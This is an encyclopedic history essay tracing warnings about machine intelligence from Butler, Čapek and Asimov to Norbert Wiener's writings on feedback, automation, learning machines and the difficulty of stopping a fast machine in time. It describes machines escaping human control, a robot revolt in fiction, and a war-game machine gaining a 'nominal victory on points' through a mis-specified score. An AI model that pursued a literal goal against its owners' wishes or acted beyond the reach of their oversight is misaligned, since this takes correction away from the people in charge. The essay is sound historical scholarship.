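# Early warnings about machine intelligence, from Norbert Wiener to the first AI-risk organisations

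## The people, the machines and the ideas they started from

From the late 1940s onward, some thinkers warned that machines able to learn and pursue goals could come to work against the interests of the people who build them. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the first to argue this at length. The British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had worked together as wartime codebreakers, asked what would happen if a machine became more intelligent than its makers. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the question again in the 1980s and 1990s. His readers included transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. One of them, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded an institute in 2000 that became the first organisation devoted to the problem.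 The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom established the subject at the University of Oxford in 2005.

Wiener's vocabulary came from control engineering, and a reader needs a few of its terms before his warnings make sense.

### Feedback and cybernetics

Wiener's simplest example of feedback in *Cybernetics* (1948) is a household thermostat. Feedback is control in which a system compares its results with its goal and corrects its next action. Somebody sets a temperature, and the thermostat opens the damper or sends more oil to the burner when the house is colder than that, and cuts the fuel when it is warmer. A timer that ran the burner for twenty minutes every hour would have no feedback, because it would do the same thing on a mild night as on a freezing one. Wiener's other everyday example is a railway signalman. He pulls a lever, but snow may have bent the signal arm or ice may have jammed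 the switch. Every switch and signal therefore has a telltale in the tower that shows its actual position, and he must act on the telltale rather than on his memory of the order.

The algebra is short. In the simplest case, let a device multiply whatever reaches it by A, and subtract a share λ of its output from the incoming signal X. The output is then

AX / (1 + λA)

With λ = 1 and A = 100, the output is 0.990X. If a heavy load halves the device's power, to A = 50, the output falls only to 0.980X. Because the output hardly depends on the machine's strength, a ship's steering engine can bring the rudder to the right angle against friction. But delay in the loop can turn a correction into a push the wrong way. When λA reaches −1, the denominator, 1 + λA, is zero, and Wiener shows that beyond this limit the system swings back and forth ever more widely. A badly designed thermostat can make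 a house's temperature swing violently.

Wiener came to the subject through gunnery. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) recounts that in September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow then worked on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for calculating where a plane would be when the shell got there. Planes had become so fast relative to shells that a gunner had to aim at a point the plane had not yet reached. Extending the plane's course in a straight line works well until the first shell bursts and the pilot swerves.

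The pilot cannot swerve freely, though. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to do what he practised in training. Wiener and Bigelow treated these limits as statistical regularities. They used the record of past positions to derive the forecasting rule with the smallest mean square error (the average of the squared misses).

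Feedback mattered because one person aimed the gun and another flew the plane, so the mathematics had to cover people as well as machines. The two men concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot their mark and swing back and forth, as a faulty steering engine does. He answered at once that this was a known condition, called purpose tremor, and that it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum. Wiener calls this "a most significant confirmation". One matching symptom is weak evidence for a theory of voluntary action, but it persuaded the three of them that engineers and physiologists were studying the same thing. The predictor itself had little practical effect because conditions at the guns did not justify special apparatus for forecasting curved flight, but the mathematics was put to other uses.

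In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues named their common field cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman. It is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener wrote about its social side for general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Hong (2004) writes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that, on the cybernetic view, a person's intentional movement does not differ in essence from that of a torpedo following its target. One can follow the later warnings without accepting this large claim. They only require "goal" to mean the state towards which a machine's corrections tend, with no wish or awareness behind it. The essay *Heron's regulator, Drebbel's thermostat, and Watt's governor* attributes a purpose to a thermostat in this way, "in a philosophical sense".

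### Goals and learning machines

A goal specifies a result but leaves open how to achieve it, whereas an instruction specifies an act. Wiener illustrated this with picking up a pencil. Few people know which muscles this takes, and hardly any anatomist could do it by willing each contraction in turn. A person wills only to pick up the pencil, and the movements follow from continuous feedback about how far the hand still has to go.

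Engineers like to give machines goals because a self-correcting machine can cope with conditions nobody listed in advance, such as friction or a cold night. But the designer no longer chooses the means, and a mistake in stating the goal can do harm even when every part works. If someone mounts a thermostat next to the stove, for example, the air around it warms up, the heating shuts off, and the bedrooms get cold. The thermostat has met its goal of a certain temperature at one spot on one wall, but the owner wanted a warm house. The owner of a thermostat notices the problem and moves it. Much of the later argument concerns machines whose owners notice too late or can no longer intervene.

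Learning further reduces the designer's control. A learning machine changes how it chooses actions based on past results, while a machine with a rigid program keeps choosing the way its programmer specified. In the preface to the 1961 edition of his book, Wiener explains the difference with the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had built at IBM. The program rated each possible move by several considerations, such as the number of pieces on each side and their mobility. It gave each consideration a weight, added up the total and played the move that scored highest, which alone would make it a rigid program.

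At intervals, however, the machine scored its finished games as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and perhaps a half for a draw, and worked out which weights would have matched those scores best. Then it played on with the new weights. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer. The play that beat Samuel was not something he had written, but came from weights the machine had adjusted by his method. These adjustments changed how the machine evaluated positions, while its goal remained winning, as Samuel had set it.

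Wiener thought learning machines were as old as cybernetics, because a predictor could gather its own statistics of flight and use them to revise its forecasting rule. He also gave a practical reason to expect more of them. Researchers at MIT had found that programming a rigid machine was so difficult that they needed machines to help.

### Samuel Butler's machines

In 1863 Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, described people losing control to machines that had no goals. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared under the name "Cellarius" in the Christchurch newspaper The Press on 13 June, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

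Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that began with the lever and has already advanced to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. The watch, for example, descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines improve far faster than animals do, and people keep adding to their power to regulate themselves, which Butler expects to do for machines what intellect has done for the human race. He predicts that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are now to people.

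Butler does not expect the machines to be cruel. They will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so they will look after people as a farmer looks after his stock. This will last only until machines can reproduce without help, and Butler remarks that machinery already makes machinery and that it is in people's interest to take this further. Machines do not have to conquer anyone, because people benefit from each step that makes them more dependent on machines.

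The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler says that if readers object that this is impossible, they have proved that their servitude has already begun. That doesn't follow, since people can't give up farming either, and few would call that servitude. But Butler's joke still makes a practical point, that a society can fail to notice when it has become too late to turn back.

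Butler recalls in a preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865 for a paper named the *Reasoner*. The novel came out anonymously in 1872. Its narrator reaches a country that destroyed most of its machinery centuries earlier, and he translates the treatise that brought this about, "The Book of the Machines". The treatise adds the argument that machines could become more conscious even though they have little consciousness now, because molluscs also have little and higher animals came from creatures of that sort. It also describes people's dependence on machines more starkly than the letter did, claiming that they would die out within six weeks if they lost all their machines at once. After much haggling, the Erewhonians agreed to scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years.

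In Butler's novel, an opponent of the machine-breakers answers that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, so progress in machines is progress in people. Butler traced these pages to a second article he had sent to the same newspaper, and wrote that this view led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*. It is hard to tell how far he believed the case against the machines. Some reviewers thought the chapters mocked Darwin, which Butler denied, and he hinted that his target was the misuse of analogy.

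Later readers took seriously Butler's satirical picture of machines ruling people. In a passage that Radical Notes reposted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the automatic factory turned the dominance of machines, a metaphor in Butler, into an immediate and literal problem. He returned to the comparison in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where, as Hong describes, he contrasted the industrial machines of Butler's time with newer ones that had some power to think and communicate. Turing listed the machine chapters of *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and he named the novel again in a 1951 talk. Both men adopted Butler's outcome, in which machines control people, but not his evolutionary mechanism.

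### Robots on the stage and in the magazines

The public of the 1940s knew a more violent version from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which a factory makes artificial workers from a synthetic living substance. Čapek called them robots, from the Czech word for forced labour, and the name passed into other languages. People in the play give up work, governments arm the robots as soldiers, and the robots rise and kill every human being but one. Then they discover that they cannot make more of themselves, because somebody has burned the formula. Čapek's robots want to be masters, but the later warnings mostly concern the kind of trouble caused by the thermostat beside the stove, which wants nothing.

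Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, had tired of plots in which the creature turns on its maker. He preferred to treat robots as industrial products with safeguards, and in the story "Runaround" (1942) he set the safeguards out as the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
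3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Hong presents the laws as the expression of a fear that came true for the critics of the 1960s. Asimov also used the laws to create puzzles for his stories, so he needed laws that almost worked. In "Runaround", men send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. The order was casual, so the Second Law has a weak effect, and the robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third. Because there is danger near the pool, the robot ends up circling at the distance where the two laws balance, while the men run short of time. One of them breaks the deadlock by putting his own life at risk, so that the First Law overrides the others.

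### Chronology

| Year | Person | Work or event | Claim or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler | "Darwin among the Machines", in The Press | Machines evolve, and people come to serve them |
| 1872 | Butler | *Erewhon* | Dependence on machines makes their advance hard to reverse |
| 1920 | Karel Čapek | *R.U.R.* | Artificial workers revolt and destroy humanity |
| 1942 | Isaac Asimov | "Runaround" | Built-in laws restrain robots, with odd results |
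| 1948 | Wiener | *Cybernetics* | Feedback explains purposeful action in animals and machines |
| 1950 | Wiener | *The Human Use of Human Beings* | Selfish use of the new machines endangers people |
| 1951 | Alan Turing | "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" | Thinking machines would outstrip people and take control |
| 1960 | Wiener | "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" | Learning machines may find strategies that baffle their programmers |
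| 1965 | I. J. Good | "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Such a machine would design still better ones |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Smarter-than-human minds would make the future unpredictable |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and others | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Founded to build an AI able to improve itself |
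| 2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | *Creating Friendly AI* | Designers must make an AI's goals good for people, and lasting |
| 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | University research on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI |

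## Wiener's warnings of 1947 to 1954

In the first years after the war, Wiener worried mainly about what people would do with the new machines. He thought the machines would make war more deadly, put workers out of jobs and concentrate power. From 1949 he also wrote about machines that learn, and his remarks on whether such machines could be dangerous in themselves are hard to reconcile.

### Weapons

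A research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written during the war. Wiener refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947. He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody could assume that supplying scientific information was innocent. In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. He did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

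Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the project, because the paper belonged to the government and the company could ask for it there. He wanted to raise the moral question in public so that other scientists could decide for themselves before they received a similar request. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, writes that this stand offended or embarrassed most of Wiener's scientific colleagues, who took him seriously only as a mathematician.

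In *Cybernetics*, whose introduction he finished in November 1947, Wiener explained that he did not call for a halt because the new techniques "belong to the age", and scientists who suppressed them would leave them to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He advised his colleagues to make sure a large public understood the work, and to keep to fields such as physiology and psychology that were remote from war and exploitation.

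### Labour

The automatic factory worried Wiener more than any other machine in peacetime. In his design, a fast computer takes readings from photocells and thermometers and sends commands to motors. Gauges measure what the motors have actually done and send the results back to the computer. He thought building such factories would take only an engineering effort like the one that had produced wartime radar.

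Wiener expected computers to devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions", as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. A labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as some skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy.

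Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour. He stressed that because it works without a wage, people who compete with it must accept the conditions of slaves. He was not sure whether it would be good or bad for people to lose their menial tasks, but he was sure that the money saved should not decide the matter. He wanted a society based on "human values other than buying or selling" and expected that people would have to struggle for it.

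Wiener therefore approached the trade unions. One or two senior people in the C.I.O., a federation of American industrial unions, listened sympathetically. They agreed with him that union officials knew about wages and working conditions but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of labour.

On 13 August 1949 Wiener tried again, with a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. A leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic controls. In the letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he sketched the advice he could have given. The company should build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments and motors, and program it for each industrial purpose. Manufacturers could mass-produce the apparatus because it would suit many purposes, and it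 would lead to a car assembly line without workers. Wiener guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers out of the factories.

Wiener had turned the corporation down, but he told Reuther that his refusal would only cause a delay, since other people would soon have the same ideas. He said the union could either help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or try to have the ideas suppressed. Wiener promised to support either policy without payment. If the union did nothing, he would have to look for an honest industrial firm with a liberal labour policy, and he admitted that he knew of none that was also strong enough to keep control of the invention.

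Wiener's offer to help suppress the ideas is odd, because two years earlier he had argued that suppression would put them into worse hands. He repeats that argument in the letter, so he may have meant only that the unions should decide.

By 1954 Wiener was slightly more hopeful. He still predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", and he now included office workers, since a computer could do the accounts as well as run the production line. He expected corner shops and small garages to escape, because the equipment cost too much for them or their work varied too much. But he had attended two large meetings with business managers since the first edition, and many of the managers had seemed aware of the danger. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes a similar occasion, a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where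 Wiener, as guest of honour, warned that automatic factories might arrive too quickly.

The mass unemployment Wiener forecast did not arrive by the dates he gave. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an assessment for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute), puts American unemployment at around 6% when Wiener wrote and around 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Depression. More than a million factory workers did lose their jobs to automation in a first wave from the 1960s, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had admired, explained the delay in his comments on a paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that people in the early 1950s had not understood how much even the simplest factory jobs depend on vision.

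Wiener's forecast also includes an undated claim about what happens once machines can make the decisions of an average worker. The assessment rejects this too, on the standard economic ground that labour saved in one trade moves to another. If it takes less work to make a hot dog, some people will switch to making buns, and everyone will eat more of both. A commenter replied that horses also used to have a place in the workforce. The standard argument assumes that displaced workers will still be good enough at something else to earn a living wage, which Wiener doubted. The experience of the 1960s could not settle this, because machines then could not do most of what an average worker does.

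### Concentrated power

Some of Wiener's friends hoped that cybernetics would do enough good to make up for such harm. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to apply it to society, which they thought urgently needed help. He declined because the statistics were too poor. A good forecast needs a long series of figures collected under steady conditions, and social conditions keep changing. For example, an economist can learn little about the steel industry after the Bessemer process (a cheap way of making steel) from figures collected before it.

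At the end of the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener discussed people who hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the new science's contribution to the concentration of power. He wrote that in 1947 he had to call this "a very slight hope". He believed that power always ends up with the most unscrupulous, but offered no evidence for this claim. He did describe the world into which he and his colleagues were releasing their work as "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima".

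### From chess to government

Chapter X of *The Human Use of Human Beings* shows how a machine could add to such power. It opens with harmless devices, such as a small cart that steers towards light and a glove that lets deaf people feel speech on their fingers. Wiener then turns to machines with "very sinister possibilities", starting with one that plays chess.

No machine could play perfect chess by working out every line to the end, because the number of combinations multiplies with each move. But a computer could examine every possibility for two moves ahead, score the resulting positions and choose the move that led to the best one. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had proposed a better version that would also score factors such as control of the board and how well the pieces protected one another. If a position was still unsettled after two moves, say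 because of a check, the machine would examine further moves. Wiener accepted Shannon's estimate that such a machine would play like a strong amateur and perhaps like a master.

A still better machine would store its past games and learn from them. Wiener expected this before long, and warned that the wrong opponents could ruin such a machine, as bad riders ruin a horse. He also distinguished between constraints and preferences in its behaviour. A constraint is a feature that the builder fixes rigidly, while a preference is a statistical leaning towards some behaviour that still allows others and may change with learning. If the builder makes the rules of chess only a preference, the machine may change "without notice" into one that does something completely different. If the rules are constraints, it can learn new tactics but will go on playing legal chess.

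This was an early attempt to say which parts of a learning machine its builder should fix so that learning cannot change them. The approach works for chess because the rules are short and exact. Wiener did not explain how to write a constraint for a factory or a government, where nobody has a complete list of the acts to forbid. Even in chess, the builder cannot tell from a constraint on legal moves which legal moves the machine will come to favour.

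Shannon had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that could evaluate a military situation and choose the best move. Wiener took this seriously because officials in Washington were already studying game theory, a mathematical theory of conflict by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In this theory, each player looks for the best strategy, assuming that the opponents are doing the same.

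Wiener then turned from war to politics, quoting at length from a review of *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* identifies Dubarle as the science columnist of the Paris newspaper *Le Monde*. The review appeared there on 28 December 1948 under the title "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine"), which Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) calls sensational.

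Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population and calculate what was most likely to happen next. He thought existing machines showed that this was possible in principle, since the anti-aircraft predictor could forecast and the chess machine could pick a favourable decision. If politics is a game in von Neumann's sense, a state with such a machine would become the best-informed player at every level. It could beat everyone else without violence by offering them a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

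Dubarle did not expect the governing machine soon. It would need an enormous amount of information, and its predictions would be unstable, because people react to each turn of the game and so change its rules. He cited the Gallup Poll's failure to predict the American election of 1948. Wiener had given a similar reason for turning down Bateson and Mead, who urged him to apply cybernetics to social problems.

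But Dubarle also argued that people would be predictable only if most of them were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one player or a few. A government that relied on such forecasts would therefore have a motive to keep its citizens ignorant or docile. Dubarle feared a world state beside which Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, the Leviathan, was "nothing but a pleasant joke".

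Wiener replied that the main danger of the machine à gouverner was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He did not fear that it would "achieve autonomous control over humanity", because it was too crude to show a thousandth of a person's independent, purposeful behaviour. He also warned that political leaders might govern without the machine, using methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He wrote that people had been saved from domination by machines "so far" because machines could not yet cope with the variety of human life.

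Wiener thought a form of the machine à gouverner (governing machine) already existed on both sides of the Cold War, in groups of officials who made policy by mechanical rules. He believed the Russians had even improved on game theory by allowing for their opponents' fatigue, though his only evidence was that they seemed to act this way.

### Know-how and know-what

Wiener's proposed remedy was to think harder about purposes. He thought Americans were proud of their know-how, their skill in reaching goals, but had much less "know-what", the ability to decide what the goals should be. He described a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but cared only about the mechanism, not the music. In a 1950 remark that Sueiro Bal quotes, Wiener complained of very great engineers who "never think further than the construction of the gadget".

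Machines make this failing more harmful, and Wiener explained why with two stories about wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", as Wiener retold it, a father wishes for a hundred pounds. A man from the factory where his son works brings him that sum as compensation for the son's death. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and lets out an angry genie.

Wiener matched each story to a type of machine. A decision-making machine that cannot learn is "completely literal-minded" and pursues the goal as stated, whatever its owner meant. Wiener warned against letting it decide anything important before people had examined how it works and made sure its principles were acceptable. A machine that learns, like the genie, "will in no way be obliged" to make the decisions people would have made, or even decisions they could accept. Someone who hands it a choice remains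 responsible for the result.

Advance inspection protects people far less well from the second type, since the machine may have changed by the time it acts. Constraints would be the obvious safeguard, and Wiener had defined them a few pages earlier, but he did not return to them here. He turned instead to human organisations, writing that an army or a corporation that uses people as cogs is also a machine, and will give no better answers than a metal one if people ask it the wrong questions.

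### Could the machine itself be a danger?

The genie passage is hard to reconcile with the reply to Dubarle in the same chapter, and two other texts from these years add to the difficulty. One is an essay Wiener wrote for *The New York Times* in 1949. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, by the journalist John Markoff (2013), describes how it came to be forgotten. The newspaper's Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for a second, and then the staff wanted the first draft back to combine the two. Wiener was in Mexico by then and gave up. According to Markoff, an independent scholar found the essay among Wiener's papers at MIT in December 2012. It therefore cannot have influenced the early AI-risk writers, although some of its sentences closely resemble theirs.

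The MIT archive labels the surviving text *The Machine Age*, version 3. In it Wiener wrote that machines will do what people ask, even when people should have asked for something else, and he used the monkey's paw to illustrate this. He added that if people build machines that learn from experience, each degree of independence they grant is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Wiener wrote that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle, and that people have no reason to expect it to be well disposed towards them.

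The other text is the paper Samuel was commenting on, which he dated to 1952. In the passages Samuel quotes, Wiener held that the machine was "at a much lower level of organization and complexity" than a human being. He saw its dangers as only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not the product of an "independent will and purpose". He thought the age of the machine might become one of the greatest in human history, provided that people kept control of their means of production.

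| Date | Text | Danger from the machine itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Introduction to *Cybernetics* | Not raised; unscrupulous people will hold the power |
| 1949 | *The Machine Age* | A learning machine may defy its makers' wishes |
| About 1952 | "The Future of Automatic Machinery" | No will or purpose of its own |
| 1954 | *The Human Use of Human Beings*, reply to Dubarle | Too crude to take control |
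| 1954 | The same chapter, closing pages | A learning machine need not decide acceptably |

One explanation is that Wiener changed his mind and then changed it back. Samuel thought Wiener was complacent in 1952 because he believed computers would always take up far more space than a brain of the same power. The quotations support this for 1952. But in his 1954 book, Wiener repeated the essay's central point about learning machines in the same chapter as the denial, so his later complacency was at most partial.

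The dates are also less certain than they appear in the table, because the book first came out in 1950 and the 1954 text is a revision. Wiener marked some passages of chapter X as new, including one on the British neurologist Grey Walter's light-seeking machines. He did not mark the reply to Dubarle, and Heims wrote that several chapters stayed essentially the same. The denial may therefore date from 1950, within about a year of the essay on defiance, in which case Wiener held both views at nearly the same time.

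Political pressure explains other changes to the book better than this one. The first edition was a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings", above all by organisations in which every order comes from the top and no answer goes back. It ended with an attack on American capitalism, the FBI and the congressional committees that hunted for Communists. Most of that ending was cut in 1954, when the government declared the physicist Robert Oppenheimer a security risk. Heims thought it unsurprising that a publisher would want a different focus in such a climate, and he doubted that Wiener took much interest in the revision. The cuts made the book less of a warning about particular people who held power. But a nervous publisher had no reason to object to a warning about machines, and the passage about the genie stayed in the book.

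A better explanation is that the passages concern different machines and different kinds of danger. The reply to Dubarle is about a forecasting device of the time, and Wiener qualified it with the words "so far" and "yet". The essay is about what will follow "if we move in the direction of" learning machines. A machine can also act against its makers' wishes without having a will of its own. Samuel's checkers program had no will, but it learned weights that he had not chosen. On this reading, Wiener was consistent in denying that machines had purposes of their own and in warning that a machine that learns could act in ways its owners would not accept.

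This reading leaves some difficulties. In 1949 Wiener wrote as if the genie could bear people ill will, and in 1952 he wrote that machines embody "merely" human failings, which leaves little room for behaviour that a machine has learned for itself. He had also not yet explained why the owners of a learning machine could not switch it off when it began to go wrong. He took up that question at the end of the 1950s, when he argued that machines might act too fast for human criticism to arrive in time.

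## Wiener's argument about speed and purpose, 1959 to 1964

On 27 December 1959 Wiener lectured in Chicago at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal *Science* printed a version of it the following May. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he attacked the opinion, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

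The opinion joins two claims, that machines lack originality and that people keep control of them. Wiener rejected both. He cited the learning checkers program against the first, though Samuel, its programmer, interpreted it quite differently. He had to assume much less to reject the second. He was willing to grant that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But that understanding is no help if it takes longer than the machine takes to act, and Wiener thought it might take generations. People could therefore lose control even of a machine they could eventually understand.

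### The argument in steps

Wiener wandered through chess openings, Nelson's tactics and Bertrand Russell's logic, and he did not number his steps. In order, they are:

1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster and more precisely than people.
2. People may therefore understand how a machine performs a task only long after it has finished.
3. Criticism that arrives after the damage cannot prevent it.
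4. To step in before the damage, people need to know that something is going wrong, as well as having a way to stop the machine.
5. When a machine learns, its designer and operator lose track of many of the stages by which it reaches a decision, so this knowledge is harder to get.
6. A machine works towards the purpose people gave it, even if they wanted something else.
7. So people who start a machine they cannot stop in time must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want.

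The first step is modest, and Wiener illustrates it with a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. The second step is weaker than it looks, because people can often judge a machine's results without understanding the machine. Someone who is losing at checkers knows it without knowing how the program rates its moves. But Wiener was worried about consequences "outside the frame of the strategy of the game", which the score does not show. Similarly, a factory manager who looks only at production figures will see a record month and miss the trouble he would find in the warehouse.

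The fourth step explains why the owners of a dangerous machine could not just switch it off, a question Wiener's earlier warnings had left open. People steer by feedback, so a person in charge of a machine needs reports of what it is doing. Wiener compared the lack of such reports to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he no longer senses the position of his body. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have a working switch and still not know "until too late, when to turn it off".

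For the fifth step, Wiener described levels of policy, each requiring the study of a longer past than the one below it. At the lowest level, a game-playing machine rates each move by fixed weights. At the next, it uses the record of past games to change the weights. A chess expert works at a higher level still, judging how much of the record still matters, since old games become less relevant as theory advances. Machines had only begun to reach the second level, but Wiener saw no particular level at which they would have to stop. As they reach higher levels, less of their policy comes directly from the designer.

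This loss of understanding can occur even if the machine conceals nothing. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, gives the example of a game-playing program that weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. Anyone can read those numbers, but it is much harder to tell from them what the program will play in a position nobody has seen, or what a given move is meant to achieve. One remedy would be to run the machine slowly on test cases before trusting it at full speed, though this could miss dangers that appear only in use.

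### The timing condition

The first four steps describe a race between a machine and the people in charge of it. Wiener wrote no formula for this race. As a gloss on his argument, people can stop the machine in time only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to irreversible harm

where the clock starts when the machine begins to go wrong.

Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. The other 40,000 cost 5 cents each to make, so the owner loses $2,000 a day, and his reserves of $240,000 last 120 days. He checks his stock once a quarter and notices the surplus on day 90. He then takes 20 days to work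 out that sales will not recover and 15 more to shut down the line and cancel his glass orders. Production stops on day 125, five days after his money runs out. If he had checked monthly, he would have stopped production on day 65, after losing $130,000, and stayed in business.

Now suppose a faster control system raises output to 500,000 bottles a day while sales stay the same. The surplus costs $22,000 a day, and the reserves last just under 11 days. Even if the owner notices the surplus at once and installs a switch that stops everything instantly, he still needs 20 days to understand his sales figures, and by then he is bankrupt. This happens even though the new system is no more intelligent than the old one.

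An owner could save those 20 days by stopping the line at the first sign of anything odd and investigating afterwards. This is sensible if a false alarm loses only a day's production, but much less attractive to a general who believes the enemy will strike while his machine is off. How often people will accept false alarms therefore matters as much as how fast they think, but Wiener did not discuss it.

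Wiener told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate a lack of information, but it better fits another part of the condition, the lack of time to act. In Goethe's poem, a lazy boy uses a spell to make a broom fetch water for him, and then cannot remember the words that stop it. He sees the water rising and knows exactly what is wrong, but, as Wiener pointed out, he might drown before he finds the right charm in his master's books. In Wiener's medical terms, the boy is closer to paralysis than to ataxia.

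Wiener's argument ends with advice that later writers on AI risk would quote. When people use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot interfere in time, he wrote, they should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they "really desire" rather than a showy copy of it. If they can interfere, a roughly stated purpose may do, because they can correct it as they go. On Wiener's argument, then, people can be safe either by keeping the ability to stop the machine or by getting the purpose right at the start.

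At the end of the article, Wiener applied the same thinking to science, where the person is fast and the process is slow. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in someone's life, so a scientist cannot wait long enough to see whether his work served the ends he cared about. Wiener concluded that scientists must try to imagine where their new powers will lead, and should not assume that using them sooner is always better. He admitted that such foresight is difficult and limited.

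### Literal-mindedness

Wiener traced the sixth step to poor communication. He described people and machines as "essentially foreign to each other", and argued that if they share a task but the people have not fully conveyed its purpose, the result will disappoint them. A human servant who fetches water stops when the tub is full, because he knows what the water is for. The apprentice never told the broom to stop when the tub was full, so it kept fetching water.

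In 1954 Wiener had called only machines that cannot learn literal-minded, and had compared machines that learn to an unruly genie. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that learning machines are "also literal-minded". Both descriptions fit the checkers program, which learned new weights but still played to win. Such a machine holds rigidly to the aim people gave it and pursues it by means they may not foresee, so it combines the two dangers that Wiener had earlier kept apart.

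In *God and Golem*, Wiener blamed the disaster in "The Monkey's Paw" on a missing condition. The father who wishes for money does not say that it must not come through his son's death. Wiener also told the rest of the story, which he had left out in 1954. The parents try to correct the first wish by wishing their son back, but the second wish works just as literally, and something that is not their son in the flesh knocks at the door. They use the last wish to send it away. Being able to give another order is not much protection if the first has done something irreversible and the next may be just as badly worded.

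Wiener worried most that governments might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine must learn from experience, but gathering enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change before anyone had finished. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, which need rules for deciding who wins. If the rules leave out something people care about, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and destroys the country it was supposed to defend.

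For example, suppose the rules award a point for each enemy base destroyed and deduct nothing for losing one's own cities. A plan that destroys 61 bases and loses every city will beat a plan that destroys 60 and loses none. The program contains no error, and the machine has played the game well. The programmers could fix this case by deducting points for lost cities. But Wiener worried that they would have to think of every such condition in advance, and nobody had any experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons.

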